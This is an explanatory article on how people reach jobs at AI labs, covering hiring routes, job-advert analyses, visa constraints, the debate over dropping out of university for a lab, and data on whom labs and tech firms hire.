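# How people reach AI labs: leaving university early, immigration routes and the pull of San Francisco

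## How people get into AI labs

An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains its own advanced AI models. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; the AI groups inside Meta and Microsoft; Elon Musk's xAI; Mistral in Paris; and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. Getting a job at one depends on an applicant's education and skills, legal permission to work in the country where the lab is hiring, and living within reach of an office, which for many jobs means the San Francisco Bay Area, including Silicon Valley. People disagree about whether promising students should quit university to join a lab, whether the United States should admit fewer skilled foreigners, and whether concentrating AI research in one region helps or harms it.

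### The labs and their staff

The term "AI lab" has no precise definition. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, keeps a database of companies that train their own models as a core part of their business. It has no formal test for inclusion and gives priority to companies that have models near the frontier or matter most commercially. A company that builds an app on another company's model is not a lab in this sense.

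The largest labs employ a few thousand people each. Anthropic had around 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). OpenAI had about 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Tetley (2026), who took both numbers from a Financial Times report that relied on two unnamed people.

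Google DeepMind's staff is harder to count. The Information, a technology news site, reported 5,600 people in 2025, up from 2,500 two years before, partly because Google had moved other teams into the division, including the one behind the Gemini chatbot. *How many employees work at DeepMind?*, by the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs, gives a lower estimate of 4,013 for March 2026. That estimate is for DeepMind Technologies Ltd., the London company, and may leave out people whom Google employs elsewhere. Comparing labs is also difficult because, as Epoch AI points out, OpenAI's total includes many support staff whose counterparts at Google work in other parts of the company and may not count as AI staff.

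Only some of these people do research. Zeki Data, a British data firm, counted 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies in August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Zeki left out managers, executives, interns and customer-facing staff, and it worked from public information, so the true number is probably higher. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States were doing technical work on AI systems in March 2026. Even if all 20,900 lived in the United States, which they do not, they would make up about 4% of that workforce.

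To make a model, a lab's staff gather and clean enormous quantities of text, code and images, then run a long computation in which the model learns to predict that data. They then train it further on tasks, with feedback on how well it did, and test the result before release. Research scientists look for ways to do some part of this better. That usually means proposing a change, trying it on a small model and, if it helps, arguing for including it in the main training run, where a mistake is expensive. Research engineers build and run the underlying software. They might split one computation across thousands of chips, or find out why it stalled overnight. The two jobs overlap a great deal, and OpenAI and Anthropic both use one title, member of technical staff, for both.

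*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) describes openings at Anthropic for people to build practice environments, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from success and failure (reinforcement learning). One Anthropic team, Universes, makes highly realistic environments where a model has to work through a long task. OpenAI advertised for researchers to develop reinforcement learning with simulators and with models that practise against themselves.

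AI systems now do a good deal of this work too. *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* (Kelly, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers each use about $600 worth of AI a day on average, and that some use more than $7,000. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that the value of their coding agents' work was recently doubling about every month. This probably shifts researchers' time towards choosing experiments and checking results, and it makes fast coding, which once helped beginners stand out, less of an advantage by itself.

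### Routes in

The traditional route to a research scientist's job is a doctorate. In the United States it takes five or six years, during which a student publishes papers at the field's big conferences and often spends a summer or two as an intern at a lab. The internship works as a long interview in which the lab sees how the student handles an open problem with its tools and data, and the student learns whether they would want to work there. A job offer may follow before the thesis is finished. Papers matter because they let outsiders judge the work, but labs have become more reluctant to publish them. In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. Nolan connects this change with the departure of research-minded staff.

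Labs also hire people straight after a first degree, mostly as engineers. Without a thesis, candidates have to show ability in other ways: widely used open-source code, a strong undergraduate paper, high places in mathematics or programming contests, or a good record in an earlier job. Interviews focus on coding tests and questions about how models work. It is hard to tell from outside how often such candidates succeed. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, an anonymous and undated tally of adverts for AI safety jobs, is one of the few attempts to find out. It covers 69 jobs, of which only 11 state a minimum level of experience, with a median of four years; the share of early-career jobs on Anthropic's public board looks almost the same. Eleven adverts are weak evidence, and such a tally misses students whom labs recruit through professors or contests.

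Residencies and fellowships suit people who are strong in a related field. A residency is a paid, fixed-term job, usually lasting six months to a year, in which someone such as a physicist or software engineer learns AI research by doing it alongside the lab's staff. Google's Brain research team took its first class of one-year residents in 2016, and OpenAI has run a six-month version. At the end, the lab decides whether to offer a permanent job, having risked little on the trial. Several labs and charities run similar fellowships in AI safety research.

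People also reach AI labs through startups. In an acquihire, a lab takes over a startup's key staff, with or without buying the startup. If it doesn't buy the startup, the lab usually pays a large fee to license its technology, the startup passes money to its investors, and the people the lab wants sign new contracts. Microsoft did this with Inflection AI in March 2024, hiring two of its founders and most of its staff. That August, Google made a similar deal with Character.AI and rehired Noam Shazeer, a researcher who had left Google to start it. Shazeer helped lead Gemini, then left for OpenAI in June 2026, as Nolan reports.

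A young engineer who joins a promising startup can end up working at a lab without applying to one. But the engineer can also be left behind, as most of the staff of the coding startup Windsurf were when Google hired its chief executive and some of its researchers in July 2025. Another startup, Cognition, bought the rest of the company a few days later. People also leave labs to found startups. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo at DeepMind, left to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, which investors now value at $5.1 billion.

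Professors join later and on different terms. Some resign, some take a leave of absence, and some split the week between the university and the company. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto joined Google in 2013, when it bought the company he had formed with two students. Yann LeCun began running Facebook's AI lab the same year and kept a post at New York University. Labs hire professors partly for their reputations and for the current and former students who often come with them.

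Some people who never meant to work on AI enter the labs by less familiar routes. Anthropic hires specialists in sensitive fields to test its models for dangerous knowledge before release, at salaries in the mid-to-upper $200,000s, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026).

People who work at AI labs often move between them. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Zeki figures cited in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). In the same article, current and former staff attribute the departures to aggressive offers from rivals, frustration at falling behind, 60-hour weeks, and the hope of getting shares in a lab before it went public. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and Cameron relays an estimate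 that nearly every employee became a millionaire on paper. People who join now get shares at roughly the market price, so they have missed that gain.

### What job adverts reveal, and what they leave out

Research makes up a small share of the jobs advertised by the two biggest independent labs, OpenAI and Anthropic. In an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson sorted the roles open at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026 by type of work. Research accounted for 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related jobs were the largest category at both, having grown over the preceding year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's.

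Many of the new sales jobs are technical, with engineers working alongside customers to get the AI running in their businesses. The share of these openings rose from 5% to 11% at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. Sales jobs are also more geographically spread out than research jobs tend to be. Nearly half of the sales openings at both companies were outside the United States, chiefly in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region.

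OpenAI, a company of 4,500, had only about 50 research openings. Denain and Hutcheson found 21 openings there for work on its own chips and give these as 3% of its list, so the whole list had roughly 700 openings, of which 7% were in research.

Adverts show which jobs the labs want to fill, not who works there. Twenty adverts for one team could mean a big team that is growing or a team that does not exist yet, and a single advert for a "Research Engineer" might produce one hire, or ten, or none, as Denain and Hutcheson themselves warn. A type of job can also make up a smaller share of adverts while the number of those adverts rises, if the total is growing faster. Zeki's data suggest this is happening. Nolan reports that research and engineering staff have grown by roughly 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic since 2022. Adverts also miss many of the most important hires, because labs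 don't fill posts like Shazeer's through a careers page.

The shares also depend on how openings are categorized. An undated newsletter post, *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, puts sales at about 40% of openings at both OpenAI and Anthropic, well above Epoch's figures. It counts 708 openings across three labs, about as many as Epoch's numbers imply for OpenAI alone, so the two counts probably come from different dates or use different rules. At Google DeepMind, the post puts 36% of openings in research and only 6% in sales. Google's existing sales force sells DeepMind's models, so the contrast with the other two labs is smaller than it looks.

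Epoch AI has since started a daily archive of OpenAI's and Anthropic's job adverts, which should make trends easier to separate from noise. It has also gone through 1,604 adverts from Chinese AI companies and found a similar division. Z.ai leans towards business customers, as Anthropic does, while MiniMax and Moonshot look more like OpenAI.

### Three gates

Whichever route people take into an AI lab, they need enough training, permission to work and a suitable location. The lab decides how much training is enough and can waive a degree, but governments decide who gets a visa. Location is partly the lab's choice and partly the candidate's, since a lab can open an office abroad but seldom spreads its core teams evenly. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their head offices in San Francisco. OpenAI's British arm averaged 110 staff in 2025, according to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on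 average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). Google DeepMind began in London and still has much of its leadership there, but since August 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs it day to day, has worked from Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Engineers told Nolan that they felt power was moving the same way, which Google disputes.

A hypothetical but ordinary career shows how the gates affect one another. Meera earns a computer science degree in India, then starts a doctorate at an American university on a student visa. In her third summer she interns at a San Francisco lab, which her visa allows because the work is part of her studies. The lab offers her a permanent job starting immediately, two years before she would finish her doctorate.

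An American with the same offer could start right away. If Meera quits her degree, she gives up the student status that lets her stay in the country, so the lab would first have to get her a work visa. She decides to finish her doctorate, after which she can work for a limited time on her student visa. During that time the lab enters her in the yearly lottery for the H-1B, the main skilled-worker visa, but she isn't selected.

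The lab's lawyers then try a visa for people of extraordinary ability, which has no lottery, and build the case on the papers from Meera's doctorate. She would have had fewer papers if she had left early. If that visa fails too, the lab can move her to an office abroad, as long as someone there does her kind of work. Meera ends up in London, doing much the same job for the same employer, eight hours ahead of the rest of her team.

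## Should a promising student leave university for a lab?

Meera's visa gave her a reason to finish her doctorate that an American classmate would not have had. People who work in AI disagree about whether promising students should become early leavers, meaning students who quit a degree for a lab or a startup, or who take leave with no firm plan to return.

An undergraduate who leaves university a year early misses some courses and a degree certificate, while a doctoral student who leaves early misses the years in which people learn to choose a research problem, mostly from making a few bad choices.

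### Noam Brown's case for leaving now

Noam Brown is an OpenAI researcher who helped develop o1, the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering. In an interview published on 24 November 2026 on Sequoia Capital's podcast *Training Data*, he advised promising students to drop out and join a lab now. Sequoia is a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. Brown called this advice his most controversial opinion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI*. The interview is probably the episode titled *Why Game Theory Didn't Lead to General Intelligence*, which would fit Brown's doctoral research on programs that play poker.

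The argument comes down to five claims:

1. AI will keep advancing rapidly for the next two years.
2. AI systems are doing more and more of the work of building their successors, so research could speed up further.
3. Some students can do excellent work at a lab before they graduate.
4. Those students would learn and achieve more in a lab over the next two years than at university.
5. They can manage without the degree, or get it later.

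Brown made claims about rapid progress, AI's growing part in research, and excellent young hires. The advice also depends on students learning more in a lab and not needing the degree, but Radar Digital does not report Brown defending either point.

Brown's evidence that early leavers are talented comes from his own experience of hiring people who left before completing the final year of an undergraduate degree. He says they did exceptionally well. He also pointed out that in 2022 and 2023 researchers were already using language models to judge the quality of training data for new systems. Better models could do more of this work and so help produce even better models, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

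The interviewer asked why Brown hadn't dropped out himself. Brown, who has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, replied that he had studied before the current boom. The answer is consistent, but it makes the advice depend heavily on the next few years being different from earlier ones.

In September 2026, Noam Brown discussed the automation of AI research with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose *Noam Brown* (2026) gives the agenda. The fullest account of what Brown said about research speed is a Chinese summary by 许, *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员*. Brown thought that tripling the pace of research would be an enormous change. He couldn't rule out a gain of only 50%, or a tenfold one, and he didn't think a hundredfold jump overnight was the most likely outcome.

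His reason was that machine-learning research depends on experiments. OpenAI had run about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and Patel calculated that this amounted to some 4,000 years of one person's thinking. Mathematics needs little besides thinking, but an AI researcher has to train a model, wait for the result and use it to decide what to train next. Extra thinking does not shorten that wait by much.

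These figures give a rough idea of how much progress a student would miss by staying at university. If research ran three times as fast for two years, the student would miss six years of progress at the old pace. A 50% speedup would make it three years, and a tenfold speedup twenty. But this need not hurt the student's prospects, because everyone in the field has to keep learning new methods and a graduate can start with the latest ones. The student loses out only if the lab no longer wants beginners by then, or if the most important work is over.

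Brown's own caveats weaken the case for leaving university early. He told Sequoia that limited computing power and the need for human experts in some tasks still hold back the acceleration. If labs keep needing human experts, students have more time to become experts.

### Founders, investors and shorter degrees

Some students leave to start companies, for a similar reason. Each generation of models makes new products possible, and a small team can sometimes build one before a large company notices. Investors are keen to fund such teams while the boom lasts. A founder who waits two years may find that competitors have taken the customers and investors are funding other things.

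Students hear about Mercor, which finds skilled professionals to help AI labs train their models. Its founders, Brendan Foody, Surya Midha and Adarsh Hiremath, all left university, and in October 2025 they became the world's three youngest self-made billionaires, according to STVP, Stanford's entrepreneurship centre. The Conversations with Tyler interview *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* lists expanding the Thiel Fellowship 100,000 times among its topics. The fellowship pays at most a few dozen young people a year to skip or leave university and build something. Taken literally, that expansion would cover roughly as many people as earn a bachelor's degree in the United States each year, so it would replace university instead of serving a gifted few.

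Investors and AI companies have started to build alternatives to university on a smaller scale. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz is behind a new academy in San Francisco that offers a college alternative focused on technology careers. Open Magazine's *A College Alternative, a Call for AI Rules* (2026) lists OpenAI, Nvidia, Meta and Anthropic among the academy's backers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who left Stanford after two years to start a company, told technology interns in August that four years was too long for college, according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman says four years is too long for college* (2026). Someone could agree with him and still want students to finish a shorter degree.

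Most of these advocates have something to gain. Brown works for a company that hires such students, and the academy's backers would see its graduates first. Their argument may still be right, but a student should also listen to people with nothing to gain from it. Paul Graham has even advised against his own interests. He co-founded Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies and backed Altman's first one, yet in 2025 he advised students not to drop out to start or join a startup, because other and probably better opportunities would come along, but they couldn't get their college years back.

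Graham and the founders disagree about whether this opportunity is one of many or one of the last. Plentiful funding doesn't settle the question. If funding is still plentiful in two years, the student can graduate first, but if it runs out, a student who left will be running a young company that can't raise more money.

Founders have some protection if their product fails, because investors bear most of the financial loss and a lab may still acquihire the team. But most venture-funded companies never return their investors' money, and few profiles cover founders who went back to finish their degrees.

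### Students who left because they feared AI

Other students leave university early because they fear what AI may do. In August 2025 Forbes reported on some who had left Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for this reason. Alice Blair, who started at MIT in 2023, worried that advanced AI might kill everyone before graduation. Blair took permanent leave and became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. Adam Kaufman left Harvard for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Others in Kaufman's circle took leave and went to OpenAI.

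Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate, gave Forbes a version of the argument that doesn't depend on AI causing human extinction. He said that if AI is going to automate your career by the end of the decade, each year at college is a year taken from a short career. Students who accept this can leave for ordinary reasons, such as wanting to earn a salary while they still can.

Fear of dying before graduation is a weak reason to leave unless the danger is both large and close. If a student with two years left thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone in the next ten years, spread evenly, the risk before graduation is about 2%. If the student puts the chance at 50% within five years, the risk is about 20%, which is large enough to matter. Even then, the fear is a reason to spend the time on whatever the student values most, which could be friends or mathematics.

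It becomes a reason to work on AI only if the student's work would reduce the danger. Blair and Kaufman seem to have believed theirs would, since both went to organisations set up to reduce it. The argument is much stronger in this form. If people will settle how to control advanced AI within about three years, a student who spends two of them on coursework will have only one left in which to contribute.

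The student still has to consider who would otherwise take the job. A small safety group that can't find enough good people gains a great deal from one more, but a group with hundreds of applicants gains only the difference between the student and the next person on the list, who may have a doctorate. An employer can often tell a student which situation it is closer to. Students who are afraid of AI also have to decide whether joining one of the companies building it would make things better or worse, and people who share their fears disagree about this.

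### The case for finishing

The strongest reason to finish university is that research judgement takes years to learn. This means knowing which experiments are worth running, whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug, and when to give up on an idea. People learn it by choosing which ideas to try, waiting weeks or months for the outcome, and finding out that they were wrong. This judgement has become more valuable now that AI writes much of the code.

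Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), both in MIT's mathematics department, make the same case for mathematics in *Mathematics of the Future*. A language model can now produce a decent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no help. They expect this to push mathematicians away from competing to prove results first and towards deep understanding, judgement and communication. They want hiring committees and graduate programmes to rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring, and to stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability.

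An outsider can learn less about a candidate from a paper if a model might have written most of it, which weakens the case for finishing a doctorate for the sake of the papers. Students who leave early have the same problem with any open-source code they show instead. Both kinds of candidate will need someone who has seen how they think and will vouch for them, and universities and internships are good places to find such a person.

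Brown's supporters can reply that a lab teaches judgement faster. It has far more computing power, so a newcomer sees the results of more experiments, and their colleagues may be among the best in the world. This is a good reply for undergraduates, because a final year of lectures gives them little practice in choosing what to work on. It is less convincing for doctoral students. A lab needs its next model to work, and a new employee usually helps with somebody else's plan. A doctoral student can spend two years on a question that no company would fund, and will learn something from having chosen it. Brown's successful hires were undergraduates when they left, so we can learn little from them about quitting a doctorate.

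Success stories also leave out the people who failed. Suppose 100 students drop out with no offer, hoping that a lab will hire them, and labs hire five, who turn out to be superb. A manager at one of these labs can honestly say that every early leaver they have seen was excellent, while the other 95 are looking for work without a degree. Brown's remark about his hires shows that OpenAI chooses well among the students it considers. Judging whether another student should leave early would require figures on how early leavers fare as a group.

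Much therefore depends on whether the student already has an offer. A lab that makes one has looked at the student's work and is willing to pay for more of it, which removes most of the uncertainty that causes the 95 to fail. Advice to join the labs now is much riskier to follow for a student with only high marks and a feeling that the world is moving on than for one with a signed contract.

Another worry is that AI will take over junior work first. In July 2026 people were attributing to Brown the remark that GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, did AI research better than most human interns. That seems at odds with his advice in November. If a model can already beat most interns, a student who leaves university to do an intern's work is competing with a cheaper system that can run around the clock.

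The best reply is that a model that beats most interns doesn't beat all of them, and the advice to leave for a lab is meant for the promising ones. Labs also take on interns mainly to find people who will be good in three years, rather than for what they produce in a summer. Better models may make such people more productive, since one researcher can direct many agents at once. Finally, if labs are about to stop hiring beginners, beginners should join before that happens.

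This last point is the weakest, because it assumes that labs will keep the beginners they already have. A lab that no longer needs junior work can let its newest people go, including those who left university early. Being inside helps only if two years is long enough to become someone the models can't yet replace. Brown's advice therefore works best if AI takes over beginners' work soon but experienced researchers stay useful for a good while. If AI quickly takes over the work of both groups, the student gains only a couple of well-paid years by leaving, and if it takes over neither, there was no need to hurry.

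Employers outside the labs are less alarmed about AI than students are. Prospects' *AI early career fears rise* (2026) summarises research by a British careers service and the Institute of Student Employers. Of the students and early-career workers who responded, 13% had already changed their career plans because of AI, up from 10% a year earlier. Most employers said AI was not yet a major cause of the fall in entry-level hiring. In the full report, Prospects' *AI and Early Careers* (2026), most expected such hiring to stay steady for the next three years. AI labs will probably automate their own junior work much sooner than these ordinary British employers, but the figures are some comfort to a student who wonders whether there will be any jobs for graduates.

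### What young mathematicians say

Mathematics shows how people respond when AI becomes good at the work they are training for. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three graduate students at MIT, surveyed their peers for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026), they planned to survey only their own department, so that they could write to it about students' concerns. The questionnaire spread to nearly 60 institutions and received 268 anonymous responses from graduate students and postdoctoral researchers.

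In a survey reported in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026), about 70% of respondents said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to continue in academic mathematics after their doctorate or postdoctoral job, while 9% said they had become more likely. Some 77% felt less motivated to do research and 10% felt more motivated, while 76% thought it would be harder to get a tenured post and 7% thought it would be easier. If AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 respondents said they would be very unhappy and six said they would be very happy.

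Romero reports that 55% of them dislike using AI for research, while 31% like it. Yet more than 60% buy their own subscriptions, and about 17% spend $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. DeepTech attributes this largely to fear of falling behind in the race to publish.

These answers are weaker evidence for dropping out than they first appear. The question was about what people would do after their doctorate or postdoc, so someone who intends to finish and then join a company counts among the 70%. It also recorded only the direction of the change, so a student whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% gave the same answer as one who had decided to leave. A questionnaire passed from friend to friend also probably reaches worried people more readily than contented ones.

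The survey shows that an academic career, one of the rewards for finishing a doctorate, now looks less attractive to many of the people closest to it. That matters a great deal to a student who wants to be a professor, but much less to one who already wants to work at a lab.

The mood may also depend on when and how one asks. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes conversations with more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia, from prominent professors to students about to start a doctorate. Many were optimistic about what AI would do for their own work, at least in the near future, and a fair number said it had already helped them in limited ways. Interviews at a gathering are no more representative than a forwarded questionnaire, and professors with permanent posts have less reason to worry. But the mood may have become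 gloomier since the survey. Almost all the answers arrived before 6 October 2026, and in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years.

AI research may not go the same way, or not as fast. Brown's point about experiments applies here. A mathematician's work is mostly thinking, which AI can now do in bulk, but an AI researcher also needs computing time, which labs have to ration, so someone must decide which experiments to run. A mathematics student who leaves for a lab may therefore be moving to work that people will go on doing for longer, unless models turn out to be good at choosing experiments too.

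### A worked example

Tom is an American with one year left of a computer science degree, and a lab has offered him a job. He can drop out, take a year's leave with a guaranteed place to come back to, or finish. To compare these in money, he needs some assumptions. All the numbers here are invented for illustration:

- Period: ten years, ignoring tax, interest and pay rises.
- Pay: $300,000 a year at the lab. Elsewhere, $130,000 with a degree and $90,000 without.
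- Cost of the last year of university: $40,000.
- Success: if Tom starts now, there is a 60% chance that the lab job lasts the whole period. If he graduates first, the chance is 80%, because he will know more. A job that doesn't last ends after one year.
- Second offer: if he finishes, there is a 50% chance that the lab will still want him.
- No further chances: if the lab job ends, or never comes, Tom works elsewhere. If he was on leave, he finishes his degree first.

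| Choice | Lab job lasts | Lab job ends after a year | No second offer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop out | $3.00m | $1.11m | does not apply | $2.24m |
| Take leave | $3.00m | $1.30m | does not apply | $2.32m |
| Finish | $2.66m | $1.30m | $1.13m | $1.76m |

The average weights each outcome by its chance. If Tom finishes university, he has a 40% chance of a lab job that lasts (80% of 50%), a 10% chance of one that doesn't, and a 50% chance of no second offer.

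Taking leave is better than dropping out whatever the chance of success, because Tom earns the same if things go well and can return to his degree if they go badly. The advantage is fairly small, about $76,000 on average, but leave costs him almost nothing, so he would need a reason not to take it, such as a university that refuses to hold his place or a lab that insists on a permanent commitment.

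The choice between taking leave and finishing the degree depends mainly on the chance of a second offer. If the lab were certain to want Tom in a year's time, finishing would average $2.39 million, slightly more than taking leave. The two options break even when the chance of a second offer is about 95%. If the lab paid $200,000 instead of $300,000, the three choices would rank in the same order. If a degree made success at the lab certain, finishing would still need a 78% chance of a second offer to come out ahead. If the degree made no difference to his success, taking leave would be better even with a second offer guaranteed.

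The answer also depends on the length of the period, which is why Jurković's argument about short careers matters here. Over five years, taking leave is better even when the second offer is certain. Over thirty years, finishing is better once the chance of a second offer passes about 81%, because Tom has longer to benefit from being better at the job. People who expect human careers in AI to last for decades should therefore lean more towards finishing than people who expect them to end soon.

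The result changes if Tom has no offer. He could take leave and spend an unpaid year looking for a lab job, or finish his degree and apply during his last year. If his chance of getting a lab job is 10% either way, finishing averages $1.26 million and taking leave averages $1.11 million. Taking leave matches finishing only if his chance now is about 24%, more than double his chance after graduating. To justify leave on these numbers, a student without an offer has to believe that labs will soon become much harder to get into and that he has a realistic chance now.

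A purely financial comparison leaves out things such as friendships, the pleasure of studying, and any good or harm Tom's work might do. A doctoral student with three years left can count less on a second offer, but still has more judgement to learn. A foreign student who leaves may lose the right to work at all.

The most important factor is how likely the job is to be available later, and a student can learn something about that by asking the lab to hold the offer until graduation. If the lab agrees in writing, the student gives up little by finishing the degree. If it refuses, the student can ask the university for a year's leave and a date by which they must return.

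## Whom the labs hire and what happens to those who leave early

Tom had to guess his chances, but published figures can replace some of his guesses. They cover where lab staff studied, what labs ask of applicants, how many beginners technology companies hire, and what became of some well-known dropouts. Most of these figures describe people who got in rather than people who tried and failed.

### Degrees and universities

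About half of Anthropic's technical staff have doctorates, according to its recruitment page, *Shape how AI meets the world*. About half had no experience of machine learning before they joined, and "plenty" of staff never went to college. The company wrote this to encourage applicants and gave no number for "plenty". But the proportion with doctorates matches an early survey by an employee, who found that 12 of 24 technical staff had them: nine in physics, two in philosophy, one in biology and none in machine learning. Most of the other 12 had degrees in computer science or another technical subject, and one had only a high-school equivalency certificate.

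A doctorate is common at Anthropic, but its subject has mattered less than one might expect. This is only mildly encouraging for people who leave university early, because most of those without doctorates had finished a first degree.

Figures for other employers are vaguer. A speaker from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks millions of careers, said in a 2025 talk that roughly 40% of AI research hires had advanced degrees, according to a summary by the conference organiser AI Engineer. That includes master's degrees, so the share with doctorates must be lower.

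The universities that staff attended are easier to count, because people list them on their online profiles. Briefly's *New ranking*, which summarises a Business Insider article, describes a chart of where OpenAI's staff studied. Stanford leads by a wide margin, followed by the University of California, Berkeley, then MIT and Carnegie Mellon. The data come from workforce.ai, which tracks professional profiles, and cover only part of the company.

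A count by the careers website Resume Genius gives numbers and a method. In November 2025 it used LinkedIn to find people from 50 leading American colleges who had worked at OpenAI or Anthropic:

| University | People who have worked at OpenAI or Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Stanford | 589 |
| Berkeley | 520 |
| MIT | 300 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 255 |
| Harvard | 231 |

These five accounted for more than half of the people counted. Their share of all lab staff must be smaller, because the count leaves out foreign universities such as Oxford and Tsinghua and every American college outside the 50. It also mixes researchers with salespeople and current staff with former ones. Berkeley teaches several times as many students as MIT, so an MIT student's chance of reaching a lab is probably higher than a Berkeley student's.

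The count can't separate graduates from early leavers, because someone who left Stanford after two years usually still lists Stanford. This is its biggest flaw for a student thinking of leaving early. It does suggest that getting into one of these universities helps, through its professors, its contacts or the ability that got the student admitted. An early leaver keeps some of that advantage.

### What the adverts ask for

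Anthropic doesn't require a degree for most jobs. By January 2026 it was advertising a job paying $340,000 to $560,000 a year that required at least a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. By July its standard requirement for full-time jobs was a bachelor's degree or an equivalent mix of education, training and experience. The company's Fellows Program, which has its workspace in Berkeley, doesn't have that requirement.

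Some adverts for research jobs list a postgraduate degree among the qualifications. One from Anthropic, for work on model architecture and training methods, listed a master's or doctorate in computer science, machine learning or a related field.

OpenAI has gone further in dropping formal requirements, at least for its residency. It told Fortune (2025) that applicants need no particular education or work history, but must be as good at mathematics and programming as the people it hires full-time. This helps people who left university early if they already meet that standard, but not if they hoped to reach it on the job.

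Outside the labs, employers are more likely to require a four-year degree for jobs that need AI skills than for other jobs. Lightcast's *Degree Requirements are Dropping—But They’re Still Higher for AI Jobs* found this in almost every field when it compared adverts that mention at least one of more than 300 AI skills with other adverts for jobs that graduates usually do. A student whose lab job falls through may therefore need the degree to get the next-best job.

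Adverts also don't show who else is applying. About a quarter of OpenAI's hires over the past three years came from Google, and nearly half came from Google, Meta, Apple or Microsoft, according to Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's talent pipeline*. An early leaver who offers "equivalent experience" is often competing with people who have spent several years at one of these companies.

Competition has also grown. *State of the software engineering job market in 2026, part 2* (Gergely, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together account for 51% of requests for company-specific coaching at interviewing.io, which prepares engineers for job interviews. OpenAI accounts for 16%, which leaves about 35% for Anthropic.

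### Fewer jobs for beginners

Large technology companies, where most computer science students would look if the labs turned them down, now hire far fewer beginners than they did. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) compares hiring with 2019 levels at 12 large companies, including Google's parent Alphabet, and at young startups with prominent investors:

| Change since 2019 | 12 large companies | Young startups |
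|---|---|---|
| All hiring | down 25% | down 4% |
| Engineers | down 11% | up 7% |
| New graduates and other beginners | down about 65% | down about 76% |

The startups are hiring almost as many people as before, but they are largely choosing experienced people over beginners. In Gergely's data on a different group of larger companies, the share of recent graduates among engineering hires also fell, from nearly three in ten in 2023 to one in ten in 2025. A growing share of the graduates hired came from the top 20 American colleges for computer science.

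Figures on the age of staff show a sharper change, though part of it has a mundane explanation. *Tech used to be a mecca for young talent* (Burleigh, 2026) cites data from Pave, which makes software for managing pay. Workers aged 21 to 25 fell from 15% of staff at large public technology companies in January 2023 to 6.8% in August 2025.

If a company had hired nobody and lost nobody over those 31 months, about half of its workers in that age group would have turned 26, and the group's share would have dropped from 15% to roughly 7%. The fall could therefore come mostly from companies no longer replacing young workers as they grow older. But the average age at these companies rose by 5.1 years, about twice what aging alone would add, so the companies must also have hired older people or lost younger ones, unless Pave's mix of companies changed.

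Startups built around AI favour experienced workers even more strongly. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compared them with other startups of the same age and industry. The AI startups were 25% smaller, and the share of beginners among their staff was roughly 15% lower in relative terms. If an ordinary startup has 40 people, including 10 beginners, its AI counterpart has about 30, including six beginners. The share of senior workers was 20% higher, and the staff were especially likely to come from elite universities, according to The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds*.

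AI may have caused some of the decline in junior jobs. A Stanford study described by Fortune (2025) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen steeply, relative to other workers, in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development. The researchers tested other explanations, including higher interest rates, and judged AI the most likely cause, but said they would need more data to prove it. SignalFire also says that the hiring boom before 2023 left many experienced people competing for fewer openings.

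None of these figures isolates the AI labs, which have been growing quickly while much of the industry has not. They are useful to early leavers mainly as a guide to the alternatives. Junior jobs are scarce, and the employers who still offer them increasingly choose graduates of famous universities. This is a reason for a student with an offer to take it seriously, since another may not come, and for a student without one to stay at university.

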